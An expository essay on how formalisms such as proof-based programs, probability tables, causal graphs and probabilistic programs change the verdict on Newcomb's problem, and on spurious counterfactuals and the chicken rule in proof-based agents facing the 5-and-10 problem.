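# How the choice of formalism changes which decision problems look solved

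## Newcomb's problem written in three formal languages

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This rule is uncontroversial for most choices, but not for a small family of problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice and has already acted on the prediction. Philosophers state these problems as stories, so anyone who wants to prove that a rule of choice solves one must first represent the story as a mathematical object. There are several ways to do this, and they do not always lead to the same verdict.

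A formalism is a mathematical language that defines what a decision problem is, what an agent is, and how the agent works out what would follow if it acted in a certain way. This last step, called supposing an act, is delicate because the agent must do it for every option but will take only one. Agents act on mathematical proofs in one formalism, on probabilities in another, and on causal graphs in a third. Newcomb's problem, the oldest and best known of its kind, can be written in all three.

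### The story and its arithmetic

An agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already predicted the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the large box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing can change the contents now.

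The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), both boxes in Nozick's version were opaque, and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later versions stated the predictor's accuracy as a percentage.

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
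| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick built the case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, to set two respectable principles against each other. The first is to maximise expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Anyone who learns that the agent took only the large box should be 99% sure that it held the million, and anyone who learns that the agent took both should be 99% sure that it was empty. So the values are:

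- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability q whichever act the agent takes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when q exceeds 0.5005.

The other principle is dominance. If one act does better than another in every state of the world, and the agent cannot affect which state obtains, the agent should take the better act. Let p be the probability that the large box is full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out the reasoning for an agent who treats p as beyond its control. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

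Neither calculation contains an error. They differ because the phrase "the probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes" can be interpreted in two ways. The first calculation uses a conditional probability. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested instead using the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to one-box, the box would be full". Since the act does not cause the prediction, that probability is the same for both acts, so maximising expected utility agrees with dominance. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of this suggestion and distinguished evidential from causal decision theory, the two theories that still dominate the field.

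### A program that calls a program

A programmer might write the story as a universe program U that calls an agent program A, where A returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def U():
    small = 1000
    large = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0             # prediction
    return large if A() == 1 else small + large    # choice
```

U calls A twice, once to fill the box and once to pay the agent. Both calls run the same deterministic code and return the same answer, so the predictor is perfect. No run of U ends in $1,001,000 or $0, which rules out two of the four cells in the payoff table. The dominance argument compares the acts column by column, but here each column has only one possible entry.

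The predictor's 99% accuracy is awkward to put back. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, list chance as a weak point of agents that look for a proof of a particular outcome, since with a fallible predictor no act provably leads to the million. One fix is to have U average the payoff over a hundred equally likely cases, with the predictor wrong in one of them. U then returns 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent can again prove what each act leads to.

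A can choose by reasoning about U's source code. It cannot run U, because U calls A and neither program would ever finish. Such reasoning usually takes place in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, which has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus a principle of induction. PA can be used to reason about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. In particular, for any sentence P there is an arithmetical sentence, written □P, which states that P is provable in PA.

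Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, does away with the programs and writes Newcomb's problem directly as sentences of PA. Let A be true if the agent one-boxes, P if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, B1 if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 if it gets the million. Three equivalences make up the problem:

- P ↔ A
- B1 ↔ ¬A
- B2 ↔ P

A fourth equivalence defines the agent. The agent goes through the outcomes from best (both sums) to worst. For each one, it checks whether PA proves that one-boxing leads to it, then whether PA proves that two-boxing does, and it takes the first act for which there is such a proof. The definition of A mentions A, but only inside statements about provability, and a standard result of logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. From the first three equivalences, PA proves that one-boxing brings only the million and two-boxing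 only the $1,000, so Slepnev's agent one-boxes, though it takes a separate argument to show that no stray proof about the act not taken misleads it first. Slepnev adds that the version with programs is equivalent to this one if the programs can consult an oracle for provability, and almost equivalent if they search proofs up to a fixed size.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, matters a great deal for agents of this kind. It states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The formula □P → P says that PA is right about P, so the theorem implies that PA can prove this only for sentences it already proves. If an agent's only rule is to one-box if it finds a proof that it one-boxes, then PA can prove □A → A from the agent's source code, where A is the statement that the agent one-boxes. By Löb's theorem PA proves A, so the agent finds the proof and one-boxes regardless of the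 money at stake.

### A table of probabilities

The second way of writing the problem drops the machinery and keeps the statistics. Let r be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The whole problem is then a joint distribution over act and prediction, together with the payoffs:

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 0.99 r | 0.01 r |
| Two-boxes | 0.01 (1 − r) | 0.99 (1 − r) |

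The agent supposes an act by conditioning on it, which means keeping the row for that act and rescaling it to sum to one. The r cancels, which gives the evidential values of $990,000 and $11,000. The cancellation fails when r is zero or one. If the agent is certain that it will two-box, for example, r is zero and the upper row contains only zeros, so it can't be rescaled. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Wolfgang Spohn, observe that an agent that ignores acts of probability zero will do whatever it was already certain of doing, however bad that is.

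The table also requires slightly more than the story provides, because a record of 99% correct predictions does not by itself imply 99% accuracy in each row. Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that if everybody so far had taken only the large box, someone who always filled it would have a perfect record as a predictor. The evidential argument needs a predictor who can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

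A joint distribution doesn't specify the direction of causation. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a wet pavement. Seeing one raises the probability that it has rained, and rain raises the probability of seeing one, but pouring water on the pavement doesn't affect the weather. The same table of frequencies for rain and wetness is compatible with rain wetting pavements, wet pavements causing rain, or a third factor causing both. Distinguishing between observing a wet pavement and wetting it requires adding arrows that show what causes what.

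### A graph and an intervention

The third notation is a causal graph in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from cause to effect, and each node carries a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem the predictor observes the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning, and the agent chooses at eight:

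```
state of mind --> act -------------------> payoff
state of mind --> prediction --> box ----> payoff
```

The act and the prediction are correlated because they have a common cause, the agent's state of mind s. The joint probability of all three is P(s) × P(act | s) × P(prediction | s).

Pearl's operation do(act = a) represents setting the act from outside. It deletes every arrow into the act, fixes the act at a, and recomputes only what lies downstream. In the formula, the factor P(act | s) disappears and the other two stay the same, so the probability p of a full box is the same under do(one-box) as under do(two-box). If r is one half, p is also one half, and one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Conditioning on the same numbers gives $990,000 and $11,000. An agent that knows it follows the do-based reasoning should be nearly certain that it two-boxes, which lowers p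 to about 0.01 and the two values to $10,000 and $11,000, still $1,000 apart.

The answer a causal graph gives to Newcomb's problem depends heavily on which nodes it has. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the problem three times. The first graph has an arrow from the decision to the prediction that represents only a correlation, and applying do() as if the arrow were causal would give one-boxing. The second includes a common cause of the decision and the prediction. The third is a mechanised graph, which gives each variable an extra node for the rule that sets it, and here the predictor's rule depends on the agent's decision rule. Intervening on the decision cuts it off from the decision rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, while intervening on the decision rule changes the decision and the prediction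 together.

### Evidential, causal, functional and updateless choice

These operations let us state the main theories of choice briefly. V stands for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation.

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT).** The agent conditions on each act and takes the one with the highest E[V | act = a]. This is the act it would be most pleased to learn it had taken.
- **Causal decision theory (CDT).** The agent intervenes on the act and takes the one with the highest E[V | do(act = a)]. Whatever the act does not cause, it holds fixed.
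- **Functional decision theory (FDT).** The agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, the mathematical rule that turns its beliefs and aims into an act. Whatever else depends on that output, an accurate prediction included, changes along with the act.
- **Updateless choice.** Before observing anything, the agent picks the best policy, a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. It then does what the policy prescribes for the observation it makes, even if another act has come to look better.

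In Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that their FDT agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, the same values as under EDT. (For their EDT agent they print $999,000 instead of $990,000, evidently a slip.) EDT and FDT agree here by coincidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking lesion case shows. In that case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. If the lesion and smoking always went together, the table of probabilities would be Newcomb's with the labels changed, with a 99% chance of the million for those who refrain and a 1% chance for those who smoke. The EDT agent treats the two problems alike and refrains. The FDT agent one-boxes but smokes, because a predictor models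 its decision function and a lesion does not, a difference that cannot be derived from the table alone.

Updateless choice makes no difference in the standard version, since the agent observes nothing before it chooses. It matters in the transparent version, where the agent first sees whether the million is there.

### What a formalism has to settle

To prove that an agent solves Newcomb's problem, one first has to settle four questions. People disagree about whether the story settles them, or even describes a single problem.

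One difference is the kind of object used to represent a problem. U is a program with a slot for an agent, and it can be defined before anyone specifies the agent. The joint distribution already includes the agent's act and assigns it a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their distributions and graphs describe an agent's model of its situation, and they stipulate separately that the model is accurate. To that extent, a theorem about U is about the environment, while a theorem about a distribution is about someone's beliefs about the environment.

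The formalisms also differ in how they suppose an act the agent may not take. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one act, so it is unclear what it means to ask about the others. An agent that acts on proofs asks what follows logically from "A() = 2", and if PA can refute that sentence, everything follows from it. An agent that conditions on an act needs the act to have positive probability. Intervention is defined even for acts of probability zero, but it requires the graph's arrows as an input. This is a serious demand for FDT, because if the decision function in fact returns "one-box", then "it returns two-box" is a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what else would change if it were true. They take the graph as given and call the question of how to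 derive it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

A formalism must also specify what information the predictor has. In U, she runs the agent's own code, so her prediction accounts for any last-minute thoughts. In Yudkowsky's graph, she sees the agent's state of mind an hour before the choice, so an agent could be disposed to one-box at seven and still take both boxes at eight. In the mechanised graph, she has access to the agent's decision rule. The joint distribution gives only how often she is right, without specifying how she makes her predictions.

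The parties to the old dispute disagree most openly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky and Soares measure an agent by the average utility it would collect if it faced the problem repeatedly, and by that measure one-boxers win easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place, because it yields $1,000 more given the contents. This reasoning makes sense in a graph, where the contents stay fixed while the act varies, but not in the program U, where an agent that returned 2 instead of 1 would find the large box empty.

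## One story, several formal problems

Conditioning on the act and intervening on it lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers both maximise expected utility correctly, but in two different games, and that the story doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. If so, the disagreement doesn't show that one of the methods is the wrong way to choose, which is the usual conclusion.

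### Two games with the same payoffs

Write y for the agent's act and g for the prediction. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any distribution. They define two different games only when someone specifies who controls which factor. Wolpert and Benford name the games after the imaginary players Fearful, who one-boxes, and Realist, who two-boxes.

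In Fearful's game, the predictor's method fixes P(g | y) and the agent sets P(y). If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent one-boxes with probability r, the agent expects $990,000 × r + $11,000 × (1 − r), which is largest at r = 1.

In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(g). The agent chooses later without knowing g, so P(y | g) must be the same for every g, but the agent can set that shared value freely. If p is the probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, the agent expects $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.

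Nobody can play both games at once. If an agent one-boxes half the time, Bayes' theorem under Fearful's rules makes the probability of two-boxing 0.99 given a prediction of two-boxing and 0.01 given a prediction of one-boxing. Realist's rules require 0.5 in both cases. But then the predictor is right only half the time, so the agent has changed the predictor's accuracy just by deciding to toss a coin. Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), calls this an "over-played" game, meaning that each player makes a move the rules allow but no probability distribution fits both moves.

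A shorter proof uses the fact that P(y | g) = P(y) holds exactly when P(g | y) = P(g). The first equation holds under Realist's rules, because the choice does not depend on the prediction, but the second fails under Fearful's, because the predictor is accurate. Like Wolpert and Benford's longer proof, this one must exclude the case where the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Choice and prediction are then trivially independent however good the predictor is, and the two sets of rules no longer conflict.

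The proviso shows that the two players can agree on every probability and still disagree about how to suppose an act. If an agent is certain to two-box and the predictor is right 99% of the time, both games have the same joint distribution, with a 0.99 probability that the predictor predicted two-boxing. The games differ only in what would have happened if the agent had one-boxed. Fearful holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so the box would probably have been full, while Realist holds the prediction fixed, so it would probably have been empty.

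One diagnosis is that the original wording lacks causal information. It gives the order of events and the fact that predictions usually match acts, but not what makes them match. Once somebody supplies this, a single act maximizes expected utility. Wolpert and Benford say that their resolution needs only probability theory, with no concept of causation. That is hard to accept, since deciding who controls which factor serves much the same purpose as drawing an arrow in a causal diagram. They also concede in a footnote that ordinary game theory could express Fearful's game only by having the agent move first and the predictor respond, which contradicts the story. So the two games are not equally faithful readings of it.

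They also go too far in calling the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. The two games are incompatible at any accuracy above one half, but the advice still depends on how accurate the predictor is, because Fearful should one-box only if the accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

The most serious objection is to Realist's assumption that the act and the prediction are independent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), points out that this discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need the assumption, because they can accept that act and prediction are correlated and deny only that the act causes the prediction. Wolpert and Benford's two factorisations, which contain only those two variables, can't represent this position. Yudkowsky's graph can, because it includes the agent's state of mind as a common cause. Wolpert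 and Benford's theorem therefore rules out merging their two games, but it doesn't show that two-boxers are answering a different problem.

### One line in a program

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write Newcomb's problem as a short program. In their language an arrow draws a value at random, and OBSERVE discards every case that fails a condition. Their small box holds $1 and their large box holds $10 or nothing. Lightly paraphrased, the program is:

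```
prediction <- one-box or two-box, probability 1/2 each
choice     <- one-box or two-box, probability 1/2 each
OBSERVE(prediction = choice)
outcome    <- payoff for this prediction and choice
OBSERVE(choice = one-box)        # or two-box, to evaluate that act
RETURN(outcome)
```

The first two lines produce four equally likely cases. The third discards the two in which the prediction is wrong, leaving $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. For a predictor who is right 80% of the time, Di Lavore and her colleagues label matching pairs "correct" with probability 4/5 and mismatched pairs with probability 1/5, then observe that label instead. The program also runs if the third line is deleted.

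| Third line | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction equals choice | $10 | $1 |
| Prediction correct, 80% accuracy | $8 | $3 |
| Deleted | $5 | $6 |

Without the line, two-boxing wins because act and prediction are independent, as in Realist's game. Adding the line makes one-boxing win, at these stakes, whenever the accuracy is above 55%. The verdict therefore depends on a line that a reader of the story could easily think too obvious to write down.

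Di Lavore and colleagues conclude that proper formalisation dispels confusion. Their program does make the assumption about the predictor visible, but it also contains a less visible assumption about how to suppose an act. It evaluates one-boxing with a second OBSERVE, which conditions on the act. If the agent instead treated the third line as a report about the past, kept the resulting 50:50 distribution over predictions, and only then set its choice directly, two-boxing would be worth $6 and one-boxing $5, with the third line still in place. A causal decision theorist could accept every line about the predictor and object only to the way the program evaluates an act.

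The program also differs from the universe program U, in which prediction and act match because the same code runs twice. In this program they match because it discards half of its cases. Discarding them represents what an observer has learned about the predictor, but doesn't model how she makes her predictions.

### What the predictor knows about a coin-flipper

An agent that can set a probability can decide by tossing a coin, and the story leaves open how the predictor handles this. Slepnev distinguishes three possibilities in *How to formalize predictors*. The predictor may learn the agent's odds. It may obtain an independent sample, as if it ran the agent's decision once with a separate coin. Or it may foresee the actual result of the agent's toss.

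If she learns only the odds, she also needs a rule for turning them into a full or an empty box. One of Slepnev's examples is to fill the box unless two-boxing is certain. According to Neal, Nozick stipulated that she leaves it empty if the agent randomises at all, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has her fill it with the same probability r with which the agent one-boxes. For an agent that one-boxes half the time, the expected payoffs are:

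| What she learns | When she fills the box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | Unless two-boxing is certain | $1,000,500 |
| The odds | Never, if the agent randomises | $500 |
| The odds | With probability r | $500,500 |
| An independent sample | If the sample is one-boxing | $500,500 |
| The actual result | If the result is one-boxing | $500,500 |

If the predictor draws an independent sample from a coin-flipper's policy, the four payoffs $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 are equally likely, and their average is $500,500. If the predictor foresees the result of the flip, only $1,000,000 and $1,000 are possible, with the same average. The averages match at any odds because the payoff is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the prediction and one that depends on the act, so the correlation between them does not affect the mean. Both readings give $1,000,000 × r + $1,000 ×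 (1 − r), where r is the probability of one-boxing, so the best policy is to one-box for certain. The readings still differ in the predictor's accuracy against a coin-flipper, which is 50% for the sampling predictor and 100% for the one that foresees the result.

The rule "fill unless two-boxing is certain" leaves the agent with no best strategy. If the agent one-boxes with any probability r above zero, the box is full and the expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − r). That is $1,000,990 at r = 0.01 and $1,000,999 at r = 0.001, and halving r always increases it. The payoff approaches $1,001,000 but never reaches it, because at r = 0 the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. This jump at zero causes the problem. If the predictor instead learned r and filled the box only when it was at least one half, the agent's best strategy would be to toss a fair coin.

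Slepnev rejects the first reading for this reason and because it makes the game tree enormous. He rejects the third because a predictor who must foresee every source of randomness has to work too hard. The remaining reading, independent samples, has a technical advantage. It replaces the predictor with one more occasion on which the same player makes the same decision, so Newcomb's problem becomes a game for one player. This also works for the transparent version if the predictor samples what the player does on seeing both boxes full.

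Not all commenters on the post were convinced. One replied that the answer depends on the predictor's powers. A mind reader knows the odds before the toss, and a predictor who can calculate the movements of hand and air knows the result, unless the coin is a quantum one. Another proposed keeping all three readings and saying each time which one applies. The sharpest objection was that an unwieldy game tree doesn't justify excluding a problem from a theory of choice, and that a theory succeeds if it ranks the available acts correctly, even if no act ranks highest. Slepnev answered that he likes game theory, where games of the sampling kind always have solutions, and that it was fine if others found this a weak argument.

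He had a better argument in the same discussion. A predictor who samples repeatedly learns the odds only approximately, without the infinite precision that causes the trouble. Suppose she takes ten samples and fills the box if at least one of them is one-boxing. If r is the probability of one-boxing, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − r)¹⁰) + $1,000 × (1 − r), which peaks at about $1,000,323 when r ≈ 0.64. Neal works out a similar case with three samples and a majority vote, where the best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, for an expected gain of eight cents over certain one-boxing. Randomising a little can therefore raise the expected payoff even against a predictor who only samples, but a best policy exists. The objector's point still holds, because this argument only shows that sampling predictors are convenient, and the original story may be about another kind.

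### A predictor who works from statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted fifty-seven years because people have argued about a predictor without saying how she works. He describes one who could exist today. She sorts participants into categories, using facts such as education, height and brain volume, and knows from earlier trials what fraction of each category one-boxes. Gathering these data would require deceiving the early participants about her track record, but that is an ordinary difficulty.

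Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal also requires that nothing participants know about themselves, or notice while deliberating, changes the probability they assign to her being right given their act.

One of his examples has two categories of participant. The predictor equalises her accuracy by predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of category 1 and for everybody in category 2, which makes her right about 77% of the time for both kinds of participant. The payoffs below follow from his figures.

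| | Share of participants | Share who one-box | Chance of a full box | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Category 2 | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31.1% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers do $1,000 better. Overall, one-boxers do about $539,000 better, because most of them are in category 2 and most two-boxers are in category 1. EDT and CDT disagree about which comparison should guide the choice. EDT uses the bottom row of the table, because an agent that doesn't know its category learns something about it from its own act. CDT uses the two rows above, because no act changes an agent's category.

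Neal argues for the causal reading using a simpler, "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody and fills all the boxes if most people one-box. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it makes. Someone who is typical of the population and one-boxes should be 80% confident of a full box, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet if one person gets the million, everybody does, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers. The taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" therefore fails against two-boxers here, and Neal holds that it also fails in the statistical predictor's problem. If participants there discovered exactly which influences connected their choice with her prediction, they would take both boxes whatever those influences were, so they should also take both without knowing.

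The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT whom Neal quotes, rejects this last step. Before participants learn their category, their act is a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't. On his view these are two different problems, and an agent may rationally one-box in the first and two-box in the second. Anyone who insists that the same act must be right in both is assuming that only causal bearing matters. Neal finds the consequences absurd, because an EDT agent would sometimes pay to learn its category and then two-box regardless of the answer. This does count against Ahmed's position. But the two agree about every figure in the table, so describing the predictor in detail has removed the ambiguity about how she works but not the ambiguity about supposing an act.

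Concrete detail can also remove Newcomb's problem altogether. If a predictor relies on statistics, the problem arises only for contestants who don't know enough about those statistics to infer her prediction. Neal discusses a published vignette in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant is, and knows that such students nearly always two-box, she can infer before deciding that the large box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

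### Whether near-perfect prediction needs a simulation

Many people are most drawn to one-boxing when the predictor almost never fails, and Neal treats that case separately. He argues that the predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, because statistics would miss people whose choice depends on a stray memory or a broken pencil. If consciousness consists in the right kind of information processing, the simulated participant is conscious too, and participants cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation.

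CDT then recommends one-boxing. If the participant is equally likely to be real or simulated, and the simulated one cares about what the real one receives, taking one box instead of two gains $499,500 on average. It loses $1,000 if the participant is real, but gains $1,000,000 if the participant is simulated, because it causes the predictor to fill the box. EDT also recommends one-boxing here, so Neal concludes that CDT is right both to two-box when the predictor uses statistics and to one-box when it uses simulation.

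This division assumes that statistics cannot achieve near-perfect accuracy, but Neal's own formula allows exceptions. In another of his examples, one person in ten belongs to a group of whom 40% one-box, and nobody outside the group does. The predictor can then be right 94% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, although she has no idea which members of the group will one-box. If the group shrinks to one person in ten thousand, the same formula gives an accuracy of 99.994%. She can do this with a list of the group's members, without simulating anyone. As long as participants don't know about the list, their choice remains strong evidence of what is in the box, but by Neal's reasoning they should still take both boxes.

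Such a population would be very unlike a human one. For her accuracy to stay at 99.99%, one-boxers outside the group could make up no more than about four in a billion of the population. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes version of the problem, and 65% of them one-boxed. A rule based on their earlier answers would have identified about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, but these figures are probably too high because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the results. Neal's premise is therefore plausible as a claim about people and present-day statistics. But he also remarks that participants in the standard problem would seldom vacillate, which weakens his premise because settled people are easier to predict.

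The premise that accurate prediction requires simulation fails for agents that are programs. Neal notes that a predictor could copy a digital participant exactly and run the copy first, which is how U works. But if the program is simple enough, the predictor can work out its choice by reading the code instead of running it. For example, an agent whose entire code is "return 1" always one-boxes. So we can't tell from high accuracy alone whether an agent might be inside the predictor's simulation, and on Neal's account CDT's verdict depends on that possibility.

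## Spurious counterfactuals in agents that act on proofs

A predictor who reads the code "return 1" can deduce that the agent will one-box. An agent with access to its own source code can make the same kind of deduction about itself, and this causes trouble even when there is no predictor. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the choice has no other consequence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the problem to show how an agent can know everything about its situation, reason without error, and still take the $5.

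The universe program U pays out whatever the agent program A picks:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    search for a long time for PA proofs of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",  x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    return 10
```

The arrow is the material conditional, the "if" of ordinary mathematics. "X → Y" is true whenever X is false or Y is true, so a false statement implies everything. The agent takes the $5 if the search runs for long enough. This is surprising because the real payoffs are x = 5 and y = 10, so one would expect the search to find no proof with x > y and the agent to take the $10 by default.

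### The Löbian derivation

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)", which means that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A's search turns up a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the left half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the right half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
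5. So P is true. PA can check steps 2 to 4 from the source code, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search does turn up a proof, and A returns 5.

The derivation is valid, and P is true. The right half of P is a spurious counterfactual, a provable statement that an act has a bad outcome, true only because the agent doesn't take that act. PA also proves, from U's code alone, that taking the $10 yields 10. The two statements are consistent, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. More thought or experience won't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

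Step 2 holds only if A searches long enough to find the proof. "PA proves P" means that a proof of some length exists, but A stops searching after a fixed time. A rigorous version of the argument therefore needs a variant of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length, as well as a generous time limit. With a very short limit, A finds no proof and takes the $10, which is a better result than it gets with the longer search.

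The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent of this type isn't really maximising anything, because it is "hard-coded" to look for one arbitrary statement. The objection has some force, since Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. But an agent that treats the two options more evenly can also fail.

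### Search order and proof length

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses agents that look for a provable payoff for each act, record the first one they find, and then take the act with the highest recorded payoff. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, from which proof-based agents were developed, but updatelessness plays no part in the 5-and-10 problem because there is nothing to observe. The paper also gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. A program can search through all proofs and stop if it finds a proof of a given sentence, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves that sentence, however long the proof.

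Suppose this agent checks whether PA proves that taking the $10 bill yields 0, then 5, then 10, and starts with 5 for the $5 bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 0, so the agent records 0 for it. The agent records 5 for the $5 bill, since that implication follows from U's code, and takes the $5. This reasoning also works inside PA, so PA proves that if "the agent won't take the $10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent instead starts with 10 for the $10 bill, it records 10 and takes the right bill.

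The crucial assumption is that PA has information about the search order. A proof that taking the $10 yields 0 does no harm if the agent has already found the proof that it yields 10. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for each act, the agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff it checks, and that these two numbers for each act determine what it does. The 5-and-10 problem specifies neither a search order nor a rule for breaking ties. If ties go to the $10, the theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks is 0 for the $10 and higher than 0 for the $5. If ties go to the $5, checking 0 first for both bills is enough to make the agent take the $5.

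An agent without an oracle might reasonably look at short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works in the 5-and-10 problem because the genuine payoffs have very short proofs. It stops working when U gets more complicated, as in Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which adds a long computation to the branch of U that pays 10. The genuine proof must now include that computation, but the spurious proof doesn't use that branch and stays about as long as before. If the same branch ended by paying 0, the agent might correctly take the $5, but still for a spurious reason.

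Slepnev's main example separates the agent from the program that supplies its proofs. The agent checks each proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid and shows that some act is best. The supplier, Q, searches all possible proofs for a proof of X, the sentence stating that taking the $5 yields 5 and not taking it yields at most 5. If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent accepts it and takes the $5, which makes X true. So PA proves □X → X, and therefore X. The agent takes the wrong bill even though it checks every proof. Slepnev writes that "valid mathematical arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions".

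### The chicken rule

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) contains an agent that avoids this. It consults the oracle in three steps:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some act a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise find, for each act a, a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". Give up if some act has none.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, also called playing chicken with the universe. Vladimir Nesov, who shares credit for the model with Slepnev, had described it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

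Slepnev proves that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument works for the two bills. PA proves from U's code that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take an act that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound (proves only truths), the spurious implication has no proof. Step 2 finds only the payoffs 5 and 10, and the agent takes the $10.

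The agent's response in step 2 of the Löbian derivation has changed. A proof of P would still imply a proof that the agent won't take the $10, but an agent that checks the $10 first now responds to that proof by taking it. P would then be false, so PA can no longer establish □P → P. This argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove, so the agent cannot verify in PA that its own second step is safe.

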